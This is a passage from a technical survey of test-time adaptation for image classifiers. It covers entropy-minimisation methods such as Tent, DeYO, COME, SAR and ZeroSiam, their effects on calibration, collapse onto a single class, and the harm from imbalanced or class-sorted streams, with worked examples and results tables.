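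The paper explains the effect with a linear classifier. Some features, such as a bird's shape, go with the class in both the training data and the new data. Others, such as the background, do so only in training. An entropy step on an input with features v changes the weights in proportion to ŷv, where ŷ is +1 or −1 depending on the predicted class. The step therefore narrows the gap between the two classes' average logits whenever:

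ŷv · (average v of positive inputs − average v of negative inputs) < 0

Suppose water birds are the positive class. In the new data, they average 0.4 more than land birds on a shape feature but 0.4 less on a water-background feature. A land bird on a lake has a shape score of 0.2 and a background score of 1.0, and the model confidently predicts "water bird". Multiplying each score by the class difference for that feature and adding the results gives 0.2 × 0.4 − 1.0 × 0.4 = −0.32. Because the result is negative, an update on this picture makes the classes harder to separate. This calculation doesn't include entropy, so an image with low entropy isn't necessarily safe to learn from.

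The paper's method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), tests whether a prediction depends on shape:

1. Cut the image into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffle the patches, which destroys the object's shape but keeps local colour and texture.
2. Run the model on the shuffled image.
3. Measure how far the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen.
4. Update only on images with low entropy and a large fall, and give more weight to those with lower entropy and larger falls.

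If shuffling lowers the probability of "water bird" only from 0.90 to 0.85, the prediction probably depends on something other than shape. Setting the threshold for this drop in probability at 0.2 to 0.3 worked well on ImageNet-C.

The paper also used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the class in the training data but is misleading in the new data.

| | Waterbirds, all | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, all | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
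|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 83.2% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| SAR | 82.6% | 53.4% | 58.4% | 12.4% |
| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 67.4% |

On Waterbirds, Tent lowered average accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered accuracy in the worst group by 10.8 points. The two methods with entropy filters did slightly worse than Tent in that group.

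These datasets suit DeYO because shape identifies the class and the misleading feature survives shuffling. The test would be less useful for telling materials or textures apart. DeYO's advantage was smaller on ImageNet-C, where misleading backgrounds matter less. Under severe Gaussian noise, 6,392 of 50,000 images had low-entropy predictions. DeYO kept the 4,966 whose probability fell sharply after shuffling, and the model classified 49.1% of them correctly, compared with 33.5% of the other low-entropy images. Shape therefore added information that entropy lacked, but about half of the predictions DeYO kept were still wrong.

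DeYO averaged 48.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, 0.8 points more than EATA and 5.5 more than Tent. Most of the gain over Tent came from weighting the images, which reached 47.1% without a filter. An entropy filter alone raised Tent's accuracy from 43.1% to 44.3%, so filtering helps when low entropy is a reasonable guide to which images to keep.

Later results show that DeYO can still make a model less accurate. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which compares methods on streams sorted by class, reports 13.2% accuracy on severe zoom blur for DeYO and 25.3% for EATA. DeYO's own paper reports the same 13.2%, compared with 24.9% for the unadapted source model.

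Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) object to filters more generally in *ZeroSiam*. They argue that thresholds are hard to set for unfamiliar data, and that even if a filter chooses well, a model can still minimise the entropy of the remaining images by giving the same confident answer to all of them. When Zhang and colleagues ran Tent on images with severe snow, they tried several entropy thresholds, but accuracy and ranking still improved only briefly before getting worse.

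### Higher confidence in the same predictions

Adaptation can also damage good calibration, because an entropy step raises confidence whether or not the predictions are correct. Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a lorry". CLIP can do this without training on those particular classes, and the unadapted version serves as the source model.

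TPT, an early adaptation method for CLIP, makes 64 altered copies, or views, of a picture. It selects the views whose predictions have the lowest entropy and tunes the text prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction. TPS uses the same objective but adjusts each class's text features directly. TDA stores features from earlier confident images and compares new images with them. DPE gradually updates an image prototype and a text prototype for each class.

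Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, separated changes in confidence from changes in predictions. They used ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, and selected the images whose top prediction was the same before and after adaptation. Accuracy on these images can't change, but confidence rose sharply:

| Method | Images with the same top prediction | Rise in confidence (points) | Fall in entropy | Rise in ECE (points) |
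|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDA | 89.9% | 8.8 | 0.347 | 8.6 |
| TPT | 82.9% | 12.9 | 0.498 | 10.5 |
| DPE | 61.2% | 29.5 | 1.209 | 19.2 |
| TPS | 65.9% | 29.7 | 1.279 | 20.3 |

Jiang and colleagues call this prediction-preserving sharpening. Methods that reduced entropy more also increased calibration error more, and a similar association held across datasets when the analysis included all images. Among ImageNet-A images whose entropy fell, the largest falls came with the largest rises in confidence relative to accuracy. Images whose entropy stayed the same or rose showed no consistent relation.

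One remedy, ZAEC, compares the entropy of each adapted prediction with the entropy of unadapted CLIP's prediction. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, ZAEC raises the temperature just enough to restore the original value. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. On four variants of ImageNet, TPS raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 63.2% but also raised ECE from 5.0% to 28.5%. ZAEC reduced ECE to 8.2%.

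Restoring the source model's uncertainty makes sense only if that uncertainty was about right. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday object categories, unadapted CLIP was underconfident. DPE lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.07% to 1.69%, and ZAEC then raised it to 5.38%. A fall in entropy is a warning sign, but it does not prove that calibration has worsened.

*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* points out that TPT and related methods lower the entropy of the average prediction over altered views of an image but then classify the original image. This mismatch contributes to their miscalibration. Simply forcing the original prediction to agree with the average can cause overconfidence when the predictions for the altered views are uncertain. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) applies temperature scaling to prompt tuning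 and reports lower calibration error, but with extra computation.

Better calibration does not necessarily help a method choose better views. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) treats calibration and view selection as separate problems. It cites MTA, which weights views by how densely their features cluster. This weighting reportedly gave better results than a confidence filter.

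### Accuracy gains and calibration costs for CLIP

Independent comparisons suggest that the accuracy gains are often modest. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods on 15 datasets under the same conditions. The table shows some of the results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, averaged over ten specialised datasets, including ones of pets, cars and satellite images.

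| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 55.8% | 5.7% |
| TPS | 56.9% | 21.2% |
| C-TPT | 57.4% | 6.6% |
| TPT | 57.8% | 11.3% |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6% | 17.3% |
| ECALP | 59.4% | 32.2% |

ECALP, which spreads labels through a graph of similar images, gained the most accuracy and had by far the worst calibration. But a gain in accuracy doesn't always bring much worse calibration. C-TPT kept most of TPT's accuracy gain with less than a point of extra calibration error. *D-TPT* (2025) describes C-TPT as encouraging the text features of different classes to spread out from their common centre.

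Adaptation also worsened the ranking of pictures by confidence. Sheng and colleagues removed half the classes from the list of possible answers, then measured AUC, the chance that the model is more confident on a picture from a remaining class than on one from a removed class. Unadapted CLIP scored 66.2%, and all seven adaptation methods lowered this by 0.6 to 4.1 points. These methods adapt to one image at a time, so the drop can occur without errors building up over a stream of images.

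Some methods lowered accuracy when the starting model was not standard CLIP. On SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss, six of seven methods reduced average accuracy on the specialised datasets. Sheng and colleagues also tested TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to resist deliberately altered images. Five of six single-image methods made it less accurate. DPE reduced its average accuracy from 36.2% to 18.2%, and its accuracy on the pets dataset from 76.0% to 2.8%.

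*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods and found that results similarly depended on the type of shift. R-TPT, a version of TPT designed to withstand deliberately altered images, raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 59.6% on four natural variants of ImageNet but reduced it from 25.5% to 4.5% on ImageNet-C. BCA, which updates its estimates of each class from the stream, gained slightly on the natural variants but fell to 3.9% on ImageNet-C.

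Confidence was still useful in many of the tests. Batches with lower entropy were generally more accurate, and selecting low-entropy views added about 3.0 points to TPT's accuracy and 7.8 to TPS's. A confidence filter can therefore improve predictions even when the resulting confidence is badly calibrated.

### Conservative objectives

ZAEC changes the confidence that a model reports after adaptation, but leaves the updates alone. COME (short for "Conservatively Minimizing Entropy"), the method of Zhang and colleagues, tries to prevent overconfidence during the update by adding "I don't know" as a possible outcome. For K classes with logits f₁ to f_K, it computes:

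S = Σ exp(f_k), belief in class k = (exp(f_k) − 1)/S, uncertainty u = K/S

The beliefs and the uncertainty u add up to 1. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The beliefs are 0.58, 0.15 and 0, which leaves 0.27 for u. COME minimises the entropy of all four numbers, so it can lower entropy by raising u instead of the belief in one class.

Larger logits would shrink u, and most source models already put more weight on a class than on uncertainty. COME therefore also treats an image's logits as a vector and removes the part of the gradient that would change its length, so the update can change only its direction. The logits 2, 1 and 0 have a length of 2.24, and no vector of that length can give one of three classes a probability above 0.89. If the source model is uncertain because its logits are small, adaptation can't easily make it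 certain. A real network can still exceed this limit, because updates on one image can change the logits of another.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on confidence. As stated, it is so close to 100% with 1,000 classes that it rules out almost nothing, so their experiments are stronger evidence. These used a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at the highest severity:

| | Average accuracy | Accuracy on snow | Average false positive rate | False positive rate on snow |
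|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 39.8% | 24.5% | 67.5% | 69.1% |
| Tent | 52.8% | 10.5% | 70.1% | 95.1% |
| Tent with COME | 61.2% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 70.6% |

On snow, Tent cut the source model's accuracy by more than half and left its confidence no better than random at separating correct predictions from errors. With COME, accuracy more than doubled, and confidence separated the two about as well as before adaptation.

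The restriction on length accounts for most of the average gain. Adding only the "I don't know" outcome left Tent's average accuracy almost unchanged, at 52.7%, while the restriction alone raised it to 60.9%. Combining the two mattered more for the worst corruption, where it raised accuracy from 25.5% with the restriction alone to 51.7%.

COME can't correct the source model's confident errors. If the source model gives an image large logits for the wrong class, COME uses that low uncertainty as its reference and can push the prediction further towards that class. It also doesn't make confidence a good guide to correctness. Its average false positive rate was only one percentage point lower than the source model's, so catching 95% of errors still meant flagging about two-thirds of correct predictions.

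Chen, Niu and colleagues describe two shortcuts for lowering entropy. A model can enlarge its logits, or it can turn the logits of every image towards the same class. COME discourages the first but not the second, because it limits the confidence of each prediction without requiring predictions to differ between images. *CAMA* (2026) reports that distribution shift can compress CLIP's image features and bias its predictions, and that entropy minimisation then amplifies the bias until the predictions collapse. Its alternative objective rewards both confident predictions for individual images and varied predictions across the batch.

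## Collapse onto one class

An adapted model has collapsed when it gives one output, or only a few, whatever the input. A collapsed roadside classifier might label every picture "bus", including the cars and lorries it labelled correctly before adaptation. Entropy minimisation can cause this because giving the same answer every time with full confidence produces the lowest possible entropy.

### Why entropy permits a constant answer

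Because complete certainty gives zero entropy, a model that is certain of "bus" for every picture has the lowest possible average entropy. So does a model that is certain of the right class every time. Both are global minima, meaning that no other parameters could give a lower value, and nothing in the formula favours the accurate one. (A softmax output only approaches complete certainty, so in practice the entropy gets arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.)

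Tent adjusts less than 1% of a model's parameters, but these can be enough to produce the same prediction for every picture. In a standard vision transformer, the last normalisation layer feeds the classifier directly. If that layer's scales γ shrink to zero, its output is just the shifts β, which are the same for every picture, so the prediction is too. Enlarging β in the direction of one class's weights then brings the predicted probability of that class close to 1. Training with labels discourages this because predicting one class for everything gives a large loss on every picture of another class.

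A model can lose accuracy without collapsing. On slightly brightened CIFAR-10-C pictures, Tent lowered the classifier's accuracy by about one point, to roughly 90%. Always predicting the same class would give 10%. A collapsed model's accuracy on K equally common classes is 1/K, or 50% with two classes and 0.1% with 1,000. Random guessing scores the same, so accuracy alone doesn't prove collapse. The clearest sign is how often the model predicts each class.

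Further adaptation rarely undoes a collapse, because the entropy gradient approaches zero as predictions become certain, so new inputs barely change the model. Average accuracy over a stream can hide a late collapse, so *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* held out 20% of each medical dataset from adaptation and tested the final model on it.

### From over-prediction to collapse

Prediction bias is a gap between how often a model predicts a class and how often the class occurs. According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, collapse starts with a prediction bias that exists before adaptation. The process has four steps:

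1. Training gives each class its own cluster of features, with decision boundaries in the gaps.
2. A distribution shift moves the features but not the boundaries. Part of one cluster crosses into another class's region and merges with the cluster there, so the model over-predicts that class.
3. Tent leaves the final layer alone, so it can change only the features. Images with similar features receive similar gradients, and each step tightens the merged cluster instead of splitting it.
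4. Ambiguous images move into the over-predicted region, and the next step starts from a larger excess.

The paper's examples use a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes means and variances within each image instead of across a batch. Two examples come from ImageNet-C and the other two from WILDSCamelyon, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals with different stains and scanners. In the WILDSCamelyon examples, the model was trained on images from hospital 2 to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, then adapted to images from another hospital.

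| Data | Over-predicted class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severe fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet-C, medium Gaussian noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |

The paper suggests that fog makes photographs look like geysers. At hospital 5, half the images showed a tumour, but the source model predicted "tumour" for only 15% of images. It therefore missed at least 70% of the tumours before adaptation, and it missed all of them afterwards.

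At hospital 4, the excess of "normal" predictions fell from 13.0 percentage points to 2.6, so entropy minimisation doesn't enlarge every prediction bias. According to the paper, collapse occurs only when the initial predictions are biased enough, but the paper gives no threshold, and four examples are too few to establish one.

The type of normalisation also matters. In severe fog, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation did not collapse, and Tent more than doubled its accuracy. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar contrast under severe Gaussian noise. Tent worked well with batch normalisation but made the group-normalised network worse than its source model. New batch statistics recentre every feature, which may remove some of the bias before the first update. However, group normalisation copes better with small or unbalanced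 batches.

*CAMA* derives a related bias for vision-language models such as CLIP. If a shift compresses the image features, they all point in nearly the same direction. Suppose one class's text is closest to that direction, with a similarity m higher than the runner-up's, and every image's features are within s of the direction. That class then leads on every image by at least m − 2s. The model divides similarities by a temperature τ before applying softmax, so the leading class gets at least exp((m − 2s)/τ) times the probability of any other. With m = 0.05, s = 0.01 and τ = 0.01, this factor is about 20.

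The paper also proves that minimising entropy pushes the leading class's average probability towards 1, but the proof assumes that the model already ranks this class first for every image. Such a model gives only one answer before it adapts, so the result doesn't explain how "geyser" grew from a quarter of predictions to nearly all of them.

### Giving each predicted class equal weight

If an over-predicted class dominates the updates, reducing its influence should prevent collapse. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* does this with Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), which divides each image's entropy by the frequency of its predicted class:

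loss = (1/B) × Σ H(x) / (K × P(predicted class of x))

B is the number of images in the batch, K the number of classes and P the estimated share of predictions that go to a class. At hospital 5, P is initially 0.85 for "normal" and 0.15 for "tumour", so the weights are 0.59 and 3.33. The 85 "normal" predictions in every 100 then have a total weight of 50, as do the 15 "tumour" predictions. In the fog example, a "geyser" prediction has a weight of only 0.004.

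A batch of 64 images can't contain most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so DSBR estimates P with a moving average:

new P = α × old P + (1 − α) × share in the current batch

The moving average starts at 1/K for every class, and α is normally 0.9. Without this average, a batch of one image would always have a weight of 1/K, and DSBR would differ from Tent only by that constant factor.

In severe fog, Tent's predictions concentrated on one class within a few hundred batches. With DSBR, the initial bias disappeared by about batch 400. Averaged over all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, the group-normalised ResNet-50 scored 31.4% without adaptation, 32.2% with Tent and 48.8% with DSBR.

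The medical tests used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in each class. These are the results for the ResNet models:

| | Tumours in four organs | Mammograms | Tissue from five hospitals | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 86.6% | 59.4% | 87.4% | 42.9% |
| Tent | 88.5% | 58.8% | 87.9% | 44.3% |
| DSBR | 89.9% | 62.7% | 96.5% | 44.0% |

Tent's average accuracy over the hospitals rose by half a point, even though its accuracy collapsed to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the 20 hospital pairs. DSBR didn't collapse on any of them. Over the four datasets, DSBR's average gain was 4.2 points with these models and 2.6 points with vision transformers. However, the transformer's accuracy on brain scans fell from 37.2% to 36.5%.

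DSBR did much less to improve how models ranked images, raising average AUC by only 0.2 points. For the tissue images, AUC is the chance that a tumour gets a higher tumour score than normal tissue. The source models already had an AUC of 97.0% on the five hospitals, so they ranked most images correctly but put the cut-off between classes in the wrong place. Much of DSBR's benefit there probably came from correcting the balance of predictions rather than from recognising tumours better.

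DSBR's main weakness is that it reduces the influence of every class the model predicts often, even one that really is common. It is therefore best suited to data in which the classes occur about equally often.

### Large gradients and noisy images

Niu and colleagues concluded instead that some noisy images cause collapse by producing large gradients. They ran Tent on the group-normalised ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise and recorded the size of the gradient. At medium severity, it stayed in a stable range. At the highest severity, it rose sharply as the predictions began to concentrate on one class, then fell almost to zero.

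Clipping the gradients, which means capping their size, can prevent collapse, but the cap is hard to choose. Niu and colleagues tried clipping on a vision transformer under severe shot noise. A cap of 0.1 prevented collapse but allowed little improvement over the source model, while a cap of 1.0 did not prevent collapse. Gradient sizes also differ between models and datasets, so a cap that works for one may not work for another.

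The method SAR (short for "sharpness-aware and reliable") limits the effect of large gradients in two indirect ways. The first is its entropy filter, which skips images with an entropy of 0.4 × log K or more, including many with large gradients. With two classes, the filter excludes every prediction made with less than about 92% confidence, so it removes those near 82%, which have the strongest effect on the logits. But SAR then learns from far fewer images. Under severe Gaussian noise, only 12,710 of 50,000 passed the filter.

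The second part is a sharpness-aware update. It looks for parameters θ at which entropy stays low even after the worst small change v:

minimise over θ: the maximum of H(x; θ + v), for any v of length r or less

SAR approximates this as follows:

1. Compute the entropy gradient g at the current parameters.
2. Temporarily move the parameters a distance r in the direction that raises entropy, so that v = r × g/‖g‖. SAR uses r = 0.05.
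3. Compute a second gradient at this point.
4. Return to the original parameters and use the second gradient for the update.

The aim is to reach a flat region, where one large, noisy update would barely change the model's entropy. Each image that passes the filter needs a second forward and backward pass. The extra passes added five seconds to Tent's 110 on the ResNet-50, but in a separate comparison on a vision transformer, SAR took 382 seconds and Tent took 193.

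SAR also restores the source parameters if average entropy becomes suspiciously low, a safeguard that made no difference to the average in the following test. The table shows how each part affected the group-normalised ResNet-50 on streams sorted by class, at the highest severity:

| | Gaussian noise | Fog | Snow | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17.9% | 33.6% | 40.4% | 30.6% |
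| Entropy minimisation | 3.2% | 2.6% | 17.9% | 24.6% |
| With the filter | 34.5% | 2.4% | 20.5% | 31.7% |
| With the filter and sharpness-aware updates | 33.8% | 49.3% | 23.5% | 37.0% |

The filter was enough to prevent collapse under Gaussian noise, but in fog only the sharpness-aware update prevented it. Neither brought accuracy on snow back to the source model's level. In the medical tests, SAR matched the source model's balanced accuracy to one decimal place on all three two-class datasets.

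*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* tested the gradient explanation. It measured each image's gradient on the unadapted model, grouped the images by gradient size, and adapted a fresh model to each group. Accuracy was about the same for every group. Leaving out the images with the largest gradients didn't prevent collapse in the cases where it normally occurred. The paper concludes that the gradient spike results from collapse rather than causing it.

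The earlier example of four logits with a shared offset shows how this can happen. The net gradient starts at 0.49, then rises to 0.62 and 0.67 as the fourth input crosses the boundary and begins to push the same way as the other three. It then falls to 0.61 and 0.48 as the predictions approach certainty. The rise is much gentler than in the real network, but it occurs without any unusual input.

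The group test doesn't rule out that large gradients contribute to collapse. An image with a small gradient at the start may have a large one later, after other updates have changed the model. Large gradients could then speed up a collapse that something else started.

The paper also suggests a different reason why entropy filters help. Uncertain images lie near the decision boundary, where a shift leaves many images on the wrong side. Ignoring them opens a gap in the merged cluster, which makes the cluster easier to separate again. This explanation doesn't involve large gradients, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

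### Changes in the features before collapse

Members of the SAR team later looked inside the model. *Adapt in the Wild* tracked two properties of the features during adaptation. Redundancy measures how strongly different features correlate with one another. For D features with correlations C, it is:

R = (1/(D − 1)) × Σ C(i, j)², summed over all pairs of different features

Inequity measures the bias towards particular classes. It uses the model's prediction for the average features of a batch:

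I = log K − H(prediction for the average features)

If no class dominates, the average features should not resemble any particular class, so the model's prediction for them should be close to uniform and I should be near zero. If a three-class model gives the average features probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, I is 0.70.

Before adaptation, inequity and redundancy were both higher when the corruption was more severe. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, inequity grew at an increasing rate early in adaptation, while redundancy stayed steady at first and then rose sharply as the model collapsed. At medium severity, both remained stable. These results support the idea that the shift creates the initial bias.

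An intervention gives stronger evidence than these correlations. Before running Tent under severe Gaussian noise, the researchers took a few gradient steps to reduce redundancy and inequity. Tent's accuracy was 2.6% without this preparation, 5.1% after two steps, 16.3% after four and 33.5% after six. With the same objective, Tent therefore collapsed when the model was unprepared but exceeded the source model's 17.9% after six steps of preparation. However, the preparation changed both measures, so this test doesn't show that bias alone made the difference.

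Another test isolated the effect of inequity. On shuffled streams at the highest severity, the group-normalised ResNet-50 averaged 30.6% accuracy without adaptation and 25.1% with Tent. Adding only a penalty on inequity raised Tent's accuracy to 48.9% and cut its calibration error from 48.7% to 7.5%. A penalty on uneven average predictions, similar to SHOT's, reached only 38.2% accuracy. The average prediction over a batch of 64 images can't be even across 1,000 classes unless the model spreads individual predictions over many classes, so that penalty also makes correct predictions less certain. The inequity penalty applies to the average features instead, so individual predictions can still be confident.

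SAR², the method that came out of this work, adds both penalties to SAR:

loss = filtered, sharpness-aware entropy + a × R + b × I

SAR² calculates them from one average feature vector per predicted class. A memory bank supplies the vectors for classes missing from the current batch. On the class-sorted streams, SAR² raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy to 51.7%, from 37.2% with SAR, and it beat the source model on all 15 corruptions, including snow.

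SAR² took 226 seconds to process 50,000 images, about twice as long as SAR or Tent. A faster version took 163 seconds but was 0.4 points less accurate on mixed corruptions. The memory bank also depends on the model's predictions, so if the model assigns many images to the wrong class, their features distort that class's average.

### Two shortcuts and an asymmetric network

The ZeroSiam paper attributes collapse to the two shortcuts described earlier, enlarging the logits and turning them all towards one class. For example, doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 but leaves the order of the classes unchanged. Larger logits alone are not a collapse, because only turning them towards one class necessarily makes predictions less varied.

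Chen and colleagues measured both shortcuts while running Tent on the group-normalised ResNet-50 with severe snow. The length of the logit vectors and their centre dominance both grew rapidly. Centre dominance is the length of the average logit vector divided by the length of an individual one. It approaches 1 when all the vectors point the same way and is small when they cancel out.

They borrowed their remedy from self-supervised learning, where a network that learns to give matching outputs for two versions of an image can also collapse to a constant. ZeroSiam works as follows:

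1. Compute an image's features once.
2. Pass them directly to the classifier, which gives the prediction r that the user receives.
3. Pass them through a small linear layer, the predictor, and then to the same classifier. This gives a second prediction, o. The predictor initially leaves the features unchanged, so o and r start out equal.
4. Lower the entropy of o while penalising any difference between o and r.

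The loss is:

H(o) + α × [KL(o‖r) + KL(r‖o)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and α is 1. During the update, the method treats r as fixed, so the gradient flows only through o. The predictor is a very simple layer, and Chen and colleagues argue that it learns crude shortcuts before the rest of the network does. The two predictions then diverge, and the penalty discourages the shortcut.

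The paper claims that its design rules out a constant answer as a minimum, but the formula doesn't support this. If o and r both give "bus" with complete certainty, the entropy and both divergences are zero, and the loss can't be lower. Any protection must come from the path that training takes. The paper's theorem about that path assumes that r hasn't collapsed, and its condition on α works out to a value above 1, while the experiments use 1.

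The experimental evidence is stronger. On shuffled ImageNet-C streams at the highest severity, five networks averaged 29.0% accuracy without adaptation, 33.5% with Tent, 38.0% with SAR and 50.1% with ZeroSiam. ZeroSiam and Tent each took 193 seconds on a vision transformer.

In a harder test, the researchers used each method to adapt models only to images that the source model had misclassified, one at a time, and then tested them on the full set. Tent's average accuracy fell to 21.7%, and DeYO was less accurate than the source models in 12 of 20 combinations of network and corruption type. ZeroSiam averaged 52.0%. Press and colleagues had found that Tent could still improve a model after they removed the correctly classified images, but they used noise of medium severity.

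It is unclear whether ZeroSiam works by absorbing shortcuts. On class-sorted streams, the vision transformer reached 47.3% accuracy with Tent and 64.1% with ZeroSiam. It still reached 60.7% when ZeroSiam's predictor was random and fixed, so that it couldn't learn any shortcut. Most of the gain therefore came from making ZeroSiam's two predictions differ and penalising the difference.

ZeroSiam also adds a second learning rate, for its predictor, and Chen and colleagues set both rates separately for each network. On the ResNet-50, ZeroSiam's main rate was ten times the rate they used for Tent, which makes the main comparison between the methods harder to interpret. In a separate test on the vision transformer with equal main rates, ZeroSiam was still 11.3 to 28.2 points more accurate than Tent, and changing the predictor's rate tenfold changed accuracy by only about one point.

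### Evidence that would separate the explanations

In all three explanations, a severe shift makes collapse more likely, and minimising entropy can drive a model towards a single class. Turning all the logits towards one class is also much the same as growing prediction bias, described in terms of the model's outputs. The explanations differ mainly in whether the initial bias or a set of noisy images starts the process.

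The evidence favours the initial bias over large gradients as the cause of collapse. Removing the images with the largest initial gradients didn't prevent collapse, whereas DSBR and the inequity penalty both raised accuracy sharply without limiting gradients. But SAR's sharpness-aware update, which has no explicit correction for bias, also prevented collapse in fog. A method can interrupt collapse without acting on its original cause, so its success doesn't establish what that cause is.

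A more decisive experiment would use two sets of images with similar gradients but different balances of predicted classes. The model should collapse far more often on the unbalanced set if bias starts the collapse, and about equally often on both if noisy gradients do. Researchers would have to match the gradients throughout adaptation, because those measured at the start may not show which images become disruptive later. They could also keep the predicted classes balanced and vary the size of the gradients.

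COME's limit on logit length improved Tent's average accuracy, so growth in the logits probably contributes to the harm. Researchers could test whether it also contributes to collapse by fixing the length of the logits in the fog example and counting how many predictions still become "geyser".

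## Imbalanced classes, ordered streams and small batches

Tests of adaptation often use shuffled images, so that each batch contains a fair mixture of classes. Real streams can differ in three ways. The classes may be unequal over the whole stream, as when 80% of the vehicles passing a roadside camera are cars. They may arrive in runs, as when a convoy of lorries passes, even if every class is equally common over the day. Or the batches may be too small to represent the classes, because four images can't cover ten classes even when shuffled.

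Imbalanced classes, ordered streams and small batches often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Larger batches remove the small-batch problem but do nothing about imbalanced classes. They also do little about an ordered stream if its runs of same-class images are longer than the batch. When ImageNet-C is sorted by class, each class has 50 consecutive images, so even a batch of 64 contains only two or three of the 1,000 classes.

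### A batch with only one class

Suppose one feature separates class A, with values near +1, from class B, with values near −1. The model predicts A when the normalised value is above zero. The classes were equally common in training, so the stored mean is zero. A batch of four images arrives, all from class A, with values 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. With the stored statistics, the model classifies all four correctly.

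The batch's own mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.158. Normalising with these gives about 1.26, −1.26, 0.63 and −0.63, so the model assigns the second and fourth images to class B. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% with no gradient step, because normalisation subtracted the high average that identified the class. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) call this "over-whitening" in *NOTE*.

Milder imbalance does less damage. If A makes up a share p of the batch, and the two classes average exactly +1 and −1, the batch mean is 2p − 1. The image with the value 0.8 ends up on the wrong side only when p exceeds 90%. Classes that overlap more would suffer sooner. With a batch of one, the mean equals the value itself, so the result is zero for either class. (Image networks also average over positions in the picture, so differences within the picture survive, but the overall strength of the feature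 does not.)

Mixing old and new statistics, as Schneider and colleagues proposed, helps with small batches. With N = 16, four images from class A move the mean only to 0.2, and the model again classifies all of them correctly. But 64 such images would move the mean to 0.8, which equals the value of the weakest of the four. This happens because the formula uses every image as new evidence about the shift, even if all the images show the same class.

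Gradient updates cause a second problem, which doesn't depend on batch normalisation. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with two clusters of points. The first two batches contain only red points, and entropy minimisation makes the model more certain about them by moving the decision boundary away from them. When green points arrive in the third batch, the boundary has already moved past them, so the model labels them red. In an experiment with batches sorted by class, the model collapsed at two of three learning rates, but the entropy curves didn't show which ones.

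### Label shift on clean photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested label shift on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, without any corruption. They created the streams with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. A small value of its parameter α usually gives nearly everything to one class, while a very large value makes the classes almost equal. In the common set-up that *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) describes, the distribution sets the class proportions within each batch. With ten classes, two images from the same batch would then share a class 92% of the time at α = 0.01, 55% at 0.1 and 18% at 1, compared with 10% if the classes were equally common.

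The table shows error rates, so lower is better:

| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 7.8% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| New batch statistics only | 77.8% | 64.5% | 18.2% |
| Tent, online | 76.3% | 62.2% | 16.2% |
| Tent, episodic | 76.8% | 63.3% | 17.6% |
| SHOT, online | 39.1% | 30.0% | 10.7% |
| SHOT, episodic | 10.1% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| NOTE, online | 9.0% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| MEMO, episodic | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.5% |

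At α = 0.01, new batch statistics alone multiplied the error by ten. Tent's gradient updates then changed it by only 1.5 points, and resetting the model after each batch made almost no difference. So nearly all of Tent's harm here comes from the batch statistics and is immediate. NOTE avoids most of this harm because it doesn't normalise each image with the current batch.

The harm from SHOT, by contrast, builds up. The method's error was 39.1% online but only 10.1% with resets. Its penalty on uneven predictions probably contributes, because it pushes the model to spread predictions over several classes even when the batch contains only one.

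MEMO made far fewer mistakes than the source model, probably because of how Zhao and colleagues ran it. It normally adapts to altered copies of one image, but they summed the gradients over a whole batch before each update. If nearly every image in the batch belongs to one class, a shared update towards that class corrects the few images that the model had misclassified. The reset then discards the specialised model before the next class arrives. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

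Users also could not expect the 0.1% result, because it relies on the benchmark's oracle, which has access to the true labels. On CIFAR-100 with α = 1, MEMO's error was 28.3% with resets and 32.1% without them, compared with 31.2% for the source model.

A skewed stream can help because each image is evidence about its neighbours. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes how a method called ROID uses this. It averages the predictions in a batch to estimate how common each class is, then smooths the estimate:

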